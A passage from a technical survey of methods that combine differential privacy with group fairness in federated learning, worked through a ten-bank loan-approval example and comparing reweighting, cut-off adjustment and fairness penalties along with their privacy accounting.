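| Method | Digits | Celebrity photos | Bank account fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary private training | 20.4%, 84.8% | 16.7%, 67.8% | 0.9%, 50.0% |
| Group-specific bounds | 5.5%, 81.6% | 8.8%, 50.9% | 3.8%, 49.5% |
| Weighted gradients | 62.8%, 74.7% | 28.3%, 72.5% | 44.9%, 56.2% |
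| ASC | 75.2%, 86.3% | 64.4%, 75.9% | 46.3%, 57.8% |

ASC had the highest accuracy in every column. On the fraud data, which are closest to the ten banks' problem, it was only slightly more accurate than simple weighting, and its 46.3% accuracy for the worst group was still below random guessing. Group-specific bounds, which had worked well for Esipova and colleagues, did worse than ordinary private training on two of the three datasets. They improved at higher values of $\varepsilon$, so results at 5.90 are not a reliable indication of performance at 1.

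The privacy guarantee is also narrower than a standard one with $\varepsilon = 1$. ASC defines adjacent datasets by replacing one person with another from the same group, so the guarantee does not hide which group someone belongs to. In the fraud test, the groups combine age with whether the application was fraudulent, so the guarantee doesn't cover the fraud label, the most damaging fact in the record. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also chose the settings for every method by repeated runs scored on a validation set. They didn't count these runs against the privacy budget, which they note would be unacceptable in real use.

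### What federated training would require

The papers proposing these four remedies don't test them in federated learning. The remedies are easiest to adapt when every bank takes a single gradient step per round and secure aggregation combines the clipped gradients with shared noise. The server then receives the same sum that a central trainer would compute, so the centralised results should carry over. If the banks train for several steps before uploading, each bank's model first drifts towards fitting its own customers' data, and the centralised experiments don't show how that drift interacts with clipping.

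Each method also needs extra information from the banks, all of which must carry noise:

| Method | Extra statistics | Age bands used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Global scaling | number of gradients near or above $Z$ | no |
| Group-specific bounds | number of gradients above and below $C_0$ in each age band | yes |
| SoftAdaClip | number of gradients below $C$ | no |
| ASC | total loss in each age band, whenever the weights change | yes |

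The banks would have to agree on common values of $Z$ or $C$. If each bank scaled its gradients by its own $Z$, a bank with unusually long gradients would shrink them more than the others would. The average gradient would change direction again, this time to the disadvantage of that bank's customers. Nearly half of the phone-app bank's customers are under 30.

ASC would be the hardest to adapt. It draws a fixed number of people from each group without replacement, but no one in the federation has a list of all the younger borrowers. Each bank could instead sample its own younger borrowers at a rate the server announces, but the privacy proof would then need to cover this kind of sampling. The banks would also need to know the total size of each age band to set the rates. To keep customers' age bands private, they would have to extend the guarantee.

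Global scaling looks like the best first choice for the ten banks. It needs only one extra noisy count per round and no age bands, and it had the strongest results at moderate values of $\varepsilon$. But even if it works as well as it did on centralised data, the banks would still have roughly the 13-point gap they started with.

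## Correcting bias before or after training

The ten banks could reduce their 13-point gap by giving some loan records more weight before training, or by changing the approval cut-offs afterwards. Both corrections need group statistics only once or occasionally. A fairness penalty during training may need them in every round, so each measurement would have to be much noisier to stay within the same privacy budget.

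### Reweighting the loan records

Reweighting changes how much each record counts in the training loss. Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues (2022), in *PrivFairFL*, use weights that give every combination of group and outcome the same total influence:

$$W(s, y) = \frac{N}{4\,C(s, y)}$$

Here $C(s, y)$ is the number of records in group $s$ with outcome $y$, and $N$ is the total. If the banks' 100,000 past loans have the same mix as their test applicants, the weights are:

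| Age band and outcome | Loans | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and over, repaid | 58,333 | 0.43 |
| 30 and over, defaulted | 25,000 | 1.00 |
| Under 30, repaid | 10,000 | 2.50 |
| Under 30, defaulted | 6,667 | 3.75 |

Each row now has a total weight of 25,000, so age band no longer predicts repayment in the weighted data. For a model that can use age band, this is equivalent to changing the approval cut-off. An unweighted model approves anyone whose true probability of repaying is above 50%. The weighted model raises that cut-off to each group's average repayment rate, which is 70% for older applicants and 60% for younger ones.

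The scheme also makes lending stricter for everyone, because its weights raise defaulters from 32% of borrowers to half. Pentyala and colleagues' protocol can also use an older scheme by Kamiran and Calders, which keeps the overall default rate unchanged. Kamiran and Calders' weights, in the order of the table, would be 0.98, 1.06, 1.14 and 0.79.

Reweighting has no setting for the fairness tolerance, so the banks would find out only after training how much of the gap remains. Clipping can also cancel weights applied before it. If the banks apply the weights after clipping instead, one young defaulter can change the sum of gradients by 3.75 times the clipping bound, and the noise must grow in proportion.

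### Adding up the counts in secret

The banks need the four totals but may not want to show anyone their own counts. Pentyala and colleagues use secure multiparty computation, in which several servers jointly calculate a result from inputs that none of them can read. For example, with three servers and arithmetic that keeps only the last three digits, a bank with 500 young defaulters could split that number into the random shares 812, 347 and 341. These add up to 1,500, or 500 without the leading digit. Each server receives two of the three shares, which reveal nothing about the count on their own, though any two servers could reconstruct it together. The servers add up the shares from all ten banks to get shares of the total.

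Before anyone sees the totals, the servers add Laplace noise, an alternative to Gaussian noise that gives a guarantee with $\delta = 0$. They all contribute random bits to it, so none of them knows its value. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise in each total has a standard deviation of only 1.4, however many banks take part. Even the weight for young defaulters would typically change by less than 0.001. (If adjacent datasets differ by a replaced record instead, $\varepsilon$ doubles.)

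The banks must still trust the servers not to collude. The three-server version tolerates one corrupt server, and a slower two-server version protects the inputs even if one server is corrupt. Some versions also guard against servers that deviate from the protocol. In tests, every version computed the weights in under four seconds.

The privacy guarantee is much weaker for phones, the setting Pentyala and colleagues had in mind. It protects one record, but a phone's records all belong to the same person. In their advertising dataset, each user supplied 240 training ratings, all with the same sensitive attribute. Changing that attribute would move all 240 ratings from one group's totals to the other's, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 can't hide that. Protecting the attribute at $\varepsilon = 1$ would take 480 times as much noise.

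At $\varepsilon = 1$, reweighting had mixed results compared with private training alone. With 109 people rating adverts, it reduced the gap in true positive rates from 7.0 to 1.8 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. With 75 people rating films, it widened the gap from 2.6 to 4.2 points. The private film models had also learned very little. They were right 58.3% to 58.5% of the time, while always predicting a positive rating would have been right about 58.1% of the time.

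### Reweighting with ordinary secure aggregation

Running several independent servers is a burden for a federation that already uses secure aggregation for its model updates. El Bacha, Akram and colleagues propose SaFer-FL in *Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*. It uses the same secure aggregation for the counts. Each client submits its four counts once, along with an indicator of its group. The server sees only the sums, calculates the weights and sends them back. El Bacha and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, that all clients are honest and that a trusted dealer hands out the keys.

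SaFer-FL adds noise to the model updates but not to the counts. The server therefore learns exact totals, which have no differential privacy guarantee, although El Bacha and colleagues claim one for the entire pipeline. If an eleventh bank joined and the server recalculated the weights, it could get that bank's exact counts by subtracting the old totals from the new ones.

Their own noise mechanism would fix this cheaply. Secure aggregation works with whole numbers, so they use a whole-number version of Laplace noise:

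$$\Pr[X = k] = \frac{1 - p}{1 + p}\, p^{|k|}, \quad p = e^{-\varepsilon/\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the sensitivity. Each client adds a small random share, and the shares sum to exactly this distribution. For a count with $\varepsilon = 1$ and a sensitivity of 1, the noise is zero 46% of the time.

The protection for the model updates is also incomplete. The published algorithm has no clipping step, so nothing limits how much one record can change an update. El Bacha and colleagues don't explain how $\varepsilon$ adds up over their 300 training rounds.

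They present a new numerator for the weights as an improvement on PrivFairFL, replacing $N$ with a figure that balances the sizes of the two groups. But this multiplies all four weights by the same factor, which cancels out because their training loss divides by the sum of the weights, so any improvement must come from something else.

They tested SaFer-FL on film ratings from 75 users and on records of US criminal defendants, divided among 20 artificial clients. The groups were men and women:

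| Method | Films: accuracy | Films: gap in true positive rates | Reoffending: accuracy | Reoffending: gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 62.4% | 9.1 points | 70.8% | 12.1 points |
| SaFer-FL, no noise | 62.0% | 0.03 points | 70.4% | 2.5 points |
| SaFer-FL, $\varepsilon = 10$ | 61.2% | 2.0 points | 69.4% | 3.5 points |
| SaFer-FL, $\varepsilon = 5$ | 59.8% | 3.6 points | 68.8% | 2.9 points |
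| SaFer-FL, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 58.8% | 0.1 points | 68.0% | 7.0 points |

Without noise, reweighting closed most of the gap and reduced accuracy only slightly. With noise, accuracy fell steadily as $\varepsilon$ decreased, but the gap followed no clear pattern. The 0.1-point gap for films at $\varepsilon = 1$ means little, since that model was again barely more accurate than always predicting a positive rating.

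### Imitating a fair model

Padala, Damle and Gujar (2021), in *Federated Learning Meets Fairness and Differential Privacy*, avoid releasing group statistics. Each client first trains a fair model on its own records without noise, using a penalty whose weight grows as long as a fairness gap remains. The client then trains a second model, with clipping and noise, to reproduce the first model's predictions, and sends only the second model to the server. After the server averages these models, each client continues training the averaged model to imitate its own fair model. In their tests, the fair model took 200 passes over the data and the imitation took 20, and only those 20 count towards the privacy budget.

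The privacy proof does not account for how the second model's training targets are produced. These targets are the fair model's predictions, which depend on every record used to train the fair model. Suppose Ana's unusual loan changes the fair model's predictions for 500 other borrowers. Then 500 of the second model's clipped gradients can change, but the noise is only large enough to hide a change in one. To get the claimed guarantee, the clients would also have to train the fair model privately, which would use up the privacy budget that the method is supposed to save.

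On US census data divided among five clients, ordinary federated training reached 87% accuracy, and a group's positive rate differed from the overall rate by 17 points. Adding the fairness penalty without noise reduced this difference to 2.9 points and accuracy to 85%. The two-stage method did about as well at $\varepsilon = 10$. At smaller $\varepsilon$ it lost accuracy, and the difference did not change consistently.

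Equalised odds was harder to achieve. Women earning over $50,000 made up only 3% of the records, so Padala and colleagues used just two clients, and the penalty reduced accuracy from 87% to 80% even without noise. Each client also closes its local gap, which Hamman and Dutta's experiments showed can widen the global gap when the groups are concentrated at different clients.

### A separate cut-off for each group

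Changing the cut-offs of a finished model has the advantage of correcting any unfairness that clipping and noise added during training. The banks' model estimates each applicant's probability of repaying and approves those above 50%. To narrow the gap in approval rates, the banks could lower the cut-off for younger applicants and raise it for older ones.

Xue and Yu build on an earlier result that gives the most accurate way to do this. A single number $\tau$ sets both cut-offs:

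$$\text{older: } \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\tau}{2\pi_1}, \qquad \text{younger: } \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\tau}{2\pi_0}$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the two groups' shares of all applicants, here five sixths and one sixth. With $\tau = 0.05$, the cut-offs are 53% for older applicants and 35% for younger ones. The younger group's cut-off moves five times as far because it takes only a fifth as many decisions to change that group's approval rate by one point. $\tau$ is also the price of fairness. At these cut-offs, narrowing the gap by another percentage point costs 0.05 points of accuracy, whichever cut-off the banks move. They therefore want the smallest $\tau$ that meets their tolerance.

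Choosing fairer cut-offs for a model's predictions requires measuring the gap between groups at many possible cut-offs. In one version of PrivFairFL, clients secret-share each record's group, outcome and predicted probability among the servers. The servers count each group's correct and incorrect predictions at 1,001 cut-offs from 0 to 1, add noise to the counts and publish the results. One server then uses these results to pick the cut-offs.

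Pentyala and colleagues add only enough noise to meet the chosen $\varepsilon$ at a single cut-off. But each record contributes to a count at each of the 1,001 cut-offs, so with a nominal $\varepsilon$ of 1, the total privacy loss can reach 1,001.

On the advert ratings, this version reduced the gap in true positive rates between the groups from 7.0 to 0.8 points and left accuracy at 85.2%. The gap was small partly because both rates were close to zero. Together, the reported ratio and difference between the rates imply that in at least one of the three runs, the model recognised fewer than 2% of the adverts that one group liked.

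The servers also need about 28 hours to process 100,000 records, because they compare every record with every cut-off in encrypted form. The ten banks could avoid most of this work by counting their own applicants at each cut-off and secret-sharing only the counts.

### Finding the cut-offs with a tree of counts

Xue and Yu's algorithm, FDP-Fair, needs no secure computation, because every site adds enough noise to protect its own records. Each site first splits its records in half. Nobody's record is in both halves, so the site can use its full $\varepsilon$ on each half.

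1. From the first half, the site releases noisy group shares. For each age band, it also estimates how densely all borrowers, and those who repaid, are spread over the possible combinations of features. It does this by placing a small bump at each record and adding up the bumps. The noise is a smooth random function, since the site is releasing a whole surface and not a few numbers.
2. The server averages these estimates across sites. Dividing the density of borrowers who repaid by the density of all borrowers gives the probability of repayment for any combination of features.
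3. With the second half, each site works out the value of $\tau$ at which the decision on each applicant would change. It sorts these values into narrow intervals and sends the server a binary tree of noisy counts.
4. The server adds up counts from the trees to estimate the gap at every candidate $\tau$. If the gap is within the tolerance at $\tau = 0$, it leaves the cut-offs at 50%. Otherwise, it picks the smallest adjustment that brings the estimated gap into a narrow band around the tolerance.

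The decision for an applicant with estimated repayment probability $\eta$ changes at $\tau = 2\pi_1(\eta - \tfrac{1}{2})$ if the applicant is older and at $\tau = -2\pi_0(\eta - \tfrac{1}{2})$ if younger. An older applicant with a 56% chance of repaying is approved until $\tau$ exceeds 0.10, while a younger one with a 35% chance is approved once $\tau$ reaches 0.05. The approval rates at any $\tau$ can therefore be found by counting how many of these values lie above or below it.

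The tree makes the estimates much less noisy. With 1,024 intervals, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 24. Estimating approvals at one cut-off takes at most ten counts, so the combined noise has a standard deviation of up to 76. If a site released a separate count for every cut-off with the same privacy budget, the noise in each would have a standard deviation of 242. Releasing only the 1,024 narrow intervals and adding them up would be just as noisy in the worst case.

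The server averages the sites' gaps, weighting each site by the smaller of $N_s$ and $N_s^2\varepsilon_s^2$, where $N_s$ is its number of records. A bank with 2,000 records and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 would get a weight of 400 instead of 2,000.

The published algorithm also smooths the estimated gaps into a sequence that falls as $\tau$ rises, but it returns nothing if no such sequence is close enough to the estimates. In their experiments, Xue and Yu used a modified version that always returns an answer.

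CDP-Fair is a proposed shortcut for a single data holder. It adds the same random number to every point on the curve of the gap against $\tau$ and releases only the $\tau$ at which the shifted curve reaches the tolerance. But the privacy proof covers only the probability that the released $\tau$ falls below a given value, whereas differential privacy must hold for every set of outputs.

Whenever the cut-offs need adjusting, the released $\tau$ is the exact value at which some real applicant's decision changes. If no one else has the same value, this $\tau$ could not be released without that applicant, so differential privacy allows it a probability of at most $\delta$ when they are included. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, that limit is one in a million, but the actual probability can be as high as 4%. A single data holder would be safer using the tree.

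### Four sources of error

Xue and Yu also bound how far FDP-Fair falls short of the best classifier that meets the tolerance. For $S$ sites with $N$ records each and the same $\varepsilon$, the bound has four parts. It depends on the number of features $d$, on how smoothly the probability of repayment varies with them ($\beta$), and on how few applicants are close to the cut-off ($\gamma$). The last two columns compare the parts for ten sites with 10,000 records each, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\beta = \gamma = 1$:

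| Source of error | Size, ignoring constants and logarithms | 3 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the classifier | $(SN)^{-\beta(1+\gamma)/(2\beta+d)}$ | 0.010 | 0.147 |
| Privacy noise in the classifier | $(SN^2\varepsilon^2)^{-\beta(1+\gamma)/(2\beta+2d)}$ | 0.006 | 0.152 |
| Finding the cut-offs | $(SN)^{-(1+\gamma)/(2\gamma)}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Privacy noise in the cut-offs | $(SN^2\varepsilon^2)^{-(1+\gamma)/(2\gamma)}$ | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-9}$ |

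The two cut-off terms disappear if the best classifier already meets the tolerance.

For the cut-offs, privacy noise matters more than sampling error only if $SN^2\varepsilon^2 < SN$, or equivalently $N\varepsilon^2 < 1$. With 10,000 records per site, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.01. For the classifier, privacy noise matters more when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.32 with three features or 1.2 with ten. The noise in the density estimates is proportional to $1/h^d$, where $h$ is the width of the bumps and $d$ is the number of features. If each bump covers a fifth of every feature's range, this factor is 125 for three features and nearly 10 million for ten.

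However, the ignored constants are large. If the ten banks had 10,000 loans each and used the 1,024-interval tree at $\varepsilon = 1$, the privacy noise in the younger group's approval rate could have a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for sampling error. The two errors would be about equal at $\varepsilon = 5$, rather than 0.01. The bound is more useful for estimating how quickly each error shrinks with more data than for judging which error is larger for these banks.

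It also suggests replacing the first step, since the tree works with any model's scores. The banks could train a logistic regression privately and use FDP-Fair only to set the cut-offs. Say and colleagues take a similar approach with a single data holder, and their fairness guarantee holds no matter how poor the classifier is. They search for the correction by running noisy gradient descent on data from a separate set of people.

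Those people's outcomes don't have to be known, because demographic parity depends only on predictions and groups. A bank could include applicants it had turned away. On US census data with 102 features, Say and colleagues' method made fewer errors than two earlier private methods at both $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, with similar or smaller demographic parity gaps.

### Tests of FDP-Fair

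Xue and Yu first simulated populations with two features. The most accurate classifier without a fairness constraint was wrong 10.6% of the time and had a group gap of 55.9 points. They ran FDP-Fair 200 times in each setting, with four to six sites of 2,000 records each and $\varepsilon$ from 0.75 to 10. It generally kept the average gap within the target. It made fewer errors with more sites, a larger $\varepsilon$ or a looser tolerance.

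They then divided a fixed total of 7,200 records among one to five sites. The classifier made more errors as the number of sites increased. The bound predicts this, because $SN^2\varepsilon^2$ equals the square of the total number of records times $\varepsilon^2/S$. Moving from one site to five therefore cuts the effective sample size in the privacy terms by a factor of five.

The band around the tolerance can let the gap exceed the target. Because the server picks the smallest adjustment, the gap tends to end up near the top of the band. With a target of 30 points and a band of 3 points either way, the gap could approach 33. A bank with a strict limit should set a lower target. The reported $\varepsilon$ doesn't include the privacy loss from choosing $h$, which Xue and Yu did by cross-validation on the raw records.

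On real data, FDP-Fair predicted income from age, type of employer and education for 48,842 people in the US census, with gender as the sensitive attribute. It also predicted law school admission for 40,000 applicants, with race (white or non-white) as the sensitive attribute. On both datasets, FDP-Fair kept the gap below the target and approached the accuracy of a fair method without privacy as $\varepsilon$ increased. On the law school data, strong privacy could push one group's predicted admission rate close to zero.

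Both tests used only one site, so they show that the tree and the cut-offs work on real records but don't test the method on a real federation.

### Different populations and known ages

FDP-Fair assumes that every site's records come from the same population, which is false for the ten banks. Pooling the tree counts across banks would fix the estimate of the global gap without any additional privacy loss, but the repayment estimates would still rely on averages across different populations. Xue and Yu leave that problem to future work.

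The banks would also need to know every new applicant's age band and use it explicitly in their decisions. With the cut-offs above, they would approve a 29-year-old with a 35% chance of repaying and refuse a 30-year-old with a 52% chance. Some lenders may not be allowed to do this, even to equalise approval rates, and a loan that the 29-year-old will probably default on may not help them. Xue and Yu suggest predicting the attribute from other features when it isn't available, but anyone the model puts in the wrong group would then face the wrong cut-off. Reweighting needs the attribute only for past loans, so it is more practical for a lender that cannot use age in its decisions.

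## Enforcing fairness during training with a changing penalty

With reweighting, the banks can't tell how much of the gap will remain until they finish training, and separate cut-offs require them to use every applicant's age band. A fairness penalty avoids both problems. It adds the group gap to the quantity that training minimises, so the model learns to treat the age bands more alike, and the banks need age bands only for past borrowers. The penalty's weight is hard to choose, because too small a weight leaves the gap open and too large a weight reduces accuracy unnecessarily. The usual solution is to measure the gap during training and adjust the weight, but differential privacy adds noise to each measurement.

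### From a tolerance to a penalty

Write $L(w)$ for the average prediction loss of a model with parameters $w$, $G(w)$ for its group gap and $\tau$ for the fairness tolerance. The banks want to solve

$$\min_w L(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(w) \le \tau$$

Gradient descent can't handle a hard limit like this directly, so the standard approach turns it into a contest over a fairness weight $\lambda$:

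$$\min_w \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(w) + \lambda\,(G(w) - \tau)$$

If the gap exceeds the tolerance, the bracket is positive and a larger $\lambda$ makes the objective worse for the model. If the gap is within the tolerance, the bracket is negative and the best choice of $\lambda$ is zero. The derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is simply $G(w) - \tau$. Training therefore alternates a downhill step for the model with an uphill step for the weight:

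$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\nabla L + \lambda \nabla G), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \gamma\,(G - \tau)\big)$$

The step size $\gamma$ controls how quickly the weight reacts. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in RaCO-DP, a method for centralised data. RaCO-DP also caps the weight, which would otherwise grow forever if no model could meet the tolerance. For the model's step, it replaces approvals with approval probabilities, because a tiny change in the parameters usually changes no decisions and so gives no gradient.

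Suppose each extra 0.1 of weight narrows the banks' gap by one point, so that a weight of $\lambda$ gives a gap of $13 - 10\lambda$ points. (This relationship is invented, and a real model would take several rounds to respond.) With a tolerance of 5 points, the right weight is 0.8. Let $\gamma$ be 0.05 per percentage point:

1. At a weight of 0, the gap is 13 points, 8 above the tolerance. The weight rises by 0.40.
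2. At 0.40, the gap is 9 points, 4 above the tolerance. The weight rises by 0.20 to 0.60.
3. At 0.60, the gap is 7 points, 2 above the tolerance. The weight rises by 0.10 to 0.70.

The gap's excess over 5 points halves each time, so the gap approaches 5 points from above. If the gap had fallen to 3 points, the rule would have lowered the weight by 0.10.

### The same updates with a noisy gap

Now let the banks measure the gap on their 12,000 test applicants, with a total $\varepsilon$ of 1 for 100 rounds of measurement. If every bank adds the full noise, the error in each round has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. Errors of +9, +6 and −5 points in the first three rounds would be unremarkable:

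| Update | True gap | Measured gap | New weight | New weight without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 22.0 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.8 | −3.3 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first error makes the weight jump past 0.8, and the true gap falls within the tolerance after one update. Because of the second error, the measured gap is still above the tolerance, so the weight rises again. This narrows the true gap to 1.8 points, which is smaller than the tolerance requires, and makes the model less accurate. In the third measurement, the model appears to favour younger applicants, and the weight drops so far that the true gap widens to 5.9 points.

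In this example, the true gap would fluctuate around the tolerance throughout training, with a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. Reducing $\gamma$ to a tenth of its value cuts the standard deviation to 1.4 points, but the excess then takes about 14 rounds to halve instead of one.

A better remedy is to reduce the noise. If the banks use secure aggregation and each adds only part of the noise, the error falls from 8.5 to 2.7 points. If they also measure the gap on their 100,000 training loans, which include about 16,700 to younger borrowers, the error falls to about 0.3 points. The gap may be smaller on the training data than among new applicants, so the banks still need the test data for a final check. The difference should be small for a logistic regression trained on this many loans.

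Noise also causes a bias if the rule uses the absolute size of the gap. With an error of 8.5 points, a perfectly fair model would have an average measured gap of 6.8 points, which is above the tolerance, so the weight would keep rising. Yaghini and colleagues avoid this by using a separate limit for each direction. One weight responds when the model favours older applicants by more than 5 points, and another does the same for younger applicants. Positive and negative errors then mostly cancel out.

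### Does clipping each record still protect it?

Clipping limits a record's influence only if the record doesn't affect other records' gradients. A fairness penalty breaks this condition because it uses each group's approval rate, which is a sum divided by the group's size. Removing one record makes the group smaller, so every other record in it counts for more and its gradient changes.

Suppose a batch has five younger borrowers and the clipping bound is 1. Four of their penalty gradients point in one direction and Ana's points the opposite way, all with length 0.8, so the sum has length 2.4. Without Ana, the divisor falls from five to four, so the other four gradients grow to length 1 and their sum to 4.0. Removing her changes the sum by 1.6, even though clipping limits each gradient to length 1. If the noise were sized for a change of 1, Ana's privacy loss would be about 2.6 times what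 the banks intended.

Removing one record can have a much larger effect if it reverses the direction of the gap. Suppose the model approves 51 of 80 older borrowers in a batch and 13 of 20 younger ones. The younger group's approval rate is 1.3 points higher, so the penalty pushes it down. If Ana is one of the 13, removing her leaves 12 approvals out of 19, and the older group's rate is now higher. A penalty on the absolute gap then reverses direction for all 99 remaining borrowers. In the worst case, with the penalty dominating the loss, the sum of clipped gradients could change by 199 times the clipping bound. Per-record clipping therefore doesn't limit one record's effect to the clipping bound when training uses such a penalty.

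RaCO-DP solves this with a small noisy table. At each step, it adds up the predicted probabilities of approval and refusal in each group and adds Laplace noise to the totals. Since Ana belongs to one group and her two probabilities sum to 1, adding or removing her changes the table by 1 in total. The group sizes and the gap both come from this table. Once the noisy table is fixed, each borrower's gradient depends only on that borrower's own record, and clipping works again. The update of the fairness weight uses the same table at no further privacy cost. (The pseudocode writes the Laplace noise as having scale $1/b$, but the privacy theorem makes sense only if the scale is $b$.)

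In Yaghini and colleagues' tests, logistic regressions on some standard tabular datasets came close to the accuracy of non-private training. They attribute this to having many records per parameter and needing only a few dozen steps, which left more of the privacy budget for each. The ten banks have both advantages. A neural network with 6.4 million parameters, trained on celebrity photographs at an $\varepsilon$ of 1, reached 90% accuracy with a gap of 10 points, compared with 95% accuracy without privacy.

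Clipping can still prevent a model from meeting its target. When Yaghini and colleagues required a false negative rate of zero, RaCO-DP did not meet it at any clipping bound below 12.5, even without noise. With looser targets, smaller bounds worked. Clipping causes the same distortion that Esipova and colleagues described, but here it affects the penalty as well as the loss.

Yaghini and colleagues did not test RaCO-DP in a federation, but it consists entirely of sums. In each round, the banks could use secure aggregation to add up the table, compute clipped gradients from the noisy totals, and then add up the gradients. This would take two exchanges per round instead of one.

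### FPFL and its single local step

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Granqvist and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing fairness in private federated learning*, had already designed a penalty around sums. Their method, FPFL, compares each group's rate with the rate for everyone. For group $a$, the violation is

$$v_a = \max\big(0,\; |\text{rate}_a - \text{overall rate}| - \tau\big)$$

and the updates are

$$\lambda_a \leftarrow \lambda_a + \gamma\, v_a, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\Big(\nabla L + \sum_a (\lambda_a + c\,v_a)\,\nabla v_a\Big)$$

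The extra term $c\,v_a$, called damping, responds to the current violation at once, while $\lambda_a$ builds up over many rounds. In the census experiments, $c$ was 2 and $\gamma$ was 0.01. With a constant violation of 10 points, damping would add 0.2 to the effective weight immediately, but $\lambda_a$ would take 200 rounds to add as much. The fair models trained for only 250 rounds, so damping probably supplied much of the effective weight.

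Because $v_a$ is never negative, $\lambda_a$ can never fall. The harm is limited because the whole penalty switches off whenever the measured gap is within the tolerance, but noise still raises the weight over time. With an error of 8.5 points and a tolerance of 5, a perfectly fair model would show an average violation of 2.9 points. The accumulated weight would then apply in full whenever a measurement error switched the penalty back on.

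In each round, a client calculates the following on its own data:

- the gradient of the loss
- for each group, the total of the quantity whose rate matters, such as the number of good payers refused
- the gradient of each of those totals
- the number of people in each group who count towards the rate

Each client's numbers form one list. A secure protocol clips each list as a whole, adds up the clients' lists and adds noise to the sum. The server divides by the group sizes only after the noise is added. One client can therefore change the sum by at most the clipping bound, and the problem with shifting divisors doesn't arise.

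However, clipping the whole list can distort the measured gap. Suppose ten younger users each have one loan that they would repay, and the model would refuse two of them. The false negative rate is 20%. If the two refused users have gradients twice the allowed length, clipping halves everything they send, including the counts. They then contribute one refusal out of nine people, so FPFL measures a rate of 11% because it gives less weight to the users the model wrongly refuses. The banks could avoid this by clipping gradients and counts separately.

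FPFL allows only one gradient step per client per round because a client whose users all belong to one group has a local fairness violation of zero, since that group is the client's whole population. If such a client took several steps on its own, the penalty would have no effect on any of them, and averaging many such models would give the same result as training without a penalty. Taking a single step requires more rounds, and with two groups each upload is about three times as long as an ordinary gradient. This extra communication matters for phones but would hardly affect ten banks training a logistic regression.

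Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues tested FPFL at an $\varepsilon$ of 2. In the census data, about 16,000 artificial users held two records each on average, and the aim was equal false negative rates for men and women. In the second dataset, 3,383 users had written digits in black pen, blue pen or, for a tenth of them, simulated chalk on a blackboard, and the aim was equal accuracy. The tolerances were 2 and 4 points. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by the largest gap between any group and the overall rate:

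| Setting | Ordinary private training | FPFL |
|---|---|---|
| Census, 1,000 users per round | 84.7%, 14.8 points | 85.1%, 0.1 points |
| Census, 200 users per round | 82.8%, 17.1 points | 79.3%, 6.0 points |
| The same, with a deeper network | 80.4%, 17.4 points | 28.1%, 3.6 points |
| Digits, 100 users per round | 80.7%, 40.9 points | 9.3%, 1.5 points |
| Digits, 2,000 users per round, noise for 100 times the population | 95.1%, 15.7 points | 90.3%, 7.4 points |
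| Digits, 2,000 users per round, noise for 1,000 times the population | 95.1%, 15.3 points | 92.7%, 7.3 points |

The first row is an excellent result, but the method is fragile. With 200 users per round, the noise was larger relative to the data and FPFL missed its target. On the digits, its model was almost perfectly fair because it was no better than guessing. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues found that noise often reversed the sign of the measured gap, so the penalty pushed the model the wrong way. For the ten banks, if the measurement error were 8.5 points, a true gap of 5 points would appear as more than 5 points in the opposite direction in about 12% of rounds. With an error of 0.3 points, this would practically never happen.

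Damping seems to reduce the gap. Without damping or noise, clipped federated training on the census data ended with a gap of 5.2 points instead of 1.8. The paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated runs, so small differences between rows mean little.

### PUFFLE's target and momentum

Corbucci and colleagues wanted clients to be able to train for many steps before uploading, as in federated averaging. Their method, PUFFLE, gives every client the same target for the demographic parity gap and lets each one adjust its own fairness weight after every batch. The weight stays between 0 and 1 and shares out attention between the two goals:

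$$g = (1 - \lambda)\, g_{\text{loss}} + \lambda\, g_{\text{gap}}$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the client ignores prediction errors altogether. The weight changes with momentum, which means that each update also carries over part of the previous one:

$$u \leftarrow m\,u + (G + \text{noise} - \tau), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[0,1]}(\lambda + \rho\,u)$$

In this formula, $\rho$ is a step size, not a measure of privacy loss. With $m = 0.5$, $\rho = 0.02$ per point, a target of 5 points and measured gaps of 13, 9 and 4 points, the values of $u$ are 8, 8 and 3. The weight therefore rises from 0 to 0.16, then 0.32, then 0.38. The last update raises the weight even though the gap is already below the target. Momentum averages out some of the noise but also makes the weight slower to change direction.

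From the second round on, a client whose gap exceeds the target starts with a fairness weight of 1, so it trains only for fairness until the measured gap in some batch drops below the target. This may explain some of the accuracy that PUFFLE loses at strict targets.

To help clients with only one group, all clients send the server noisy group sizes once at the start and noisy counts of each group's positive predictions every round. Anyone reusing the server's pseudocode should check the line that divides a group's positive predictions by all groups' positive predictions. In the banks' test data, that line would give the younger applicants a rate of 14% (1,120 of 8,020 approvals) instead of 56%.

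Clients that have both groups use their own gap, which can leave the global gap in place. North Bank and South Bank, from the earlier example, each approve both age bands equally often, so their weights would stay near zero while the global gap stayed at 48 points. Corbucci and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that PUFFLE can't handle clients with opposite biases.

### Three privacy budgets, and what they leave out

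PUFFLE uses the data in three ways, each with its own noise. The clipped gradients have a budget $(\varepsilon_1, \delta_1)$, the updates of the fairness weight have $(\varepsilon_2, \delta_2)$, and the statistics for the server have $(\varepsilon_3, \delta_3)$. The totals are

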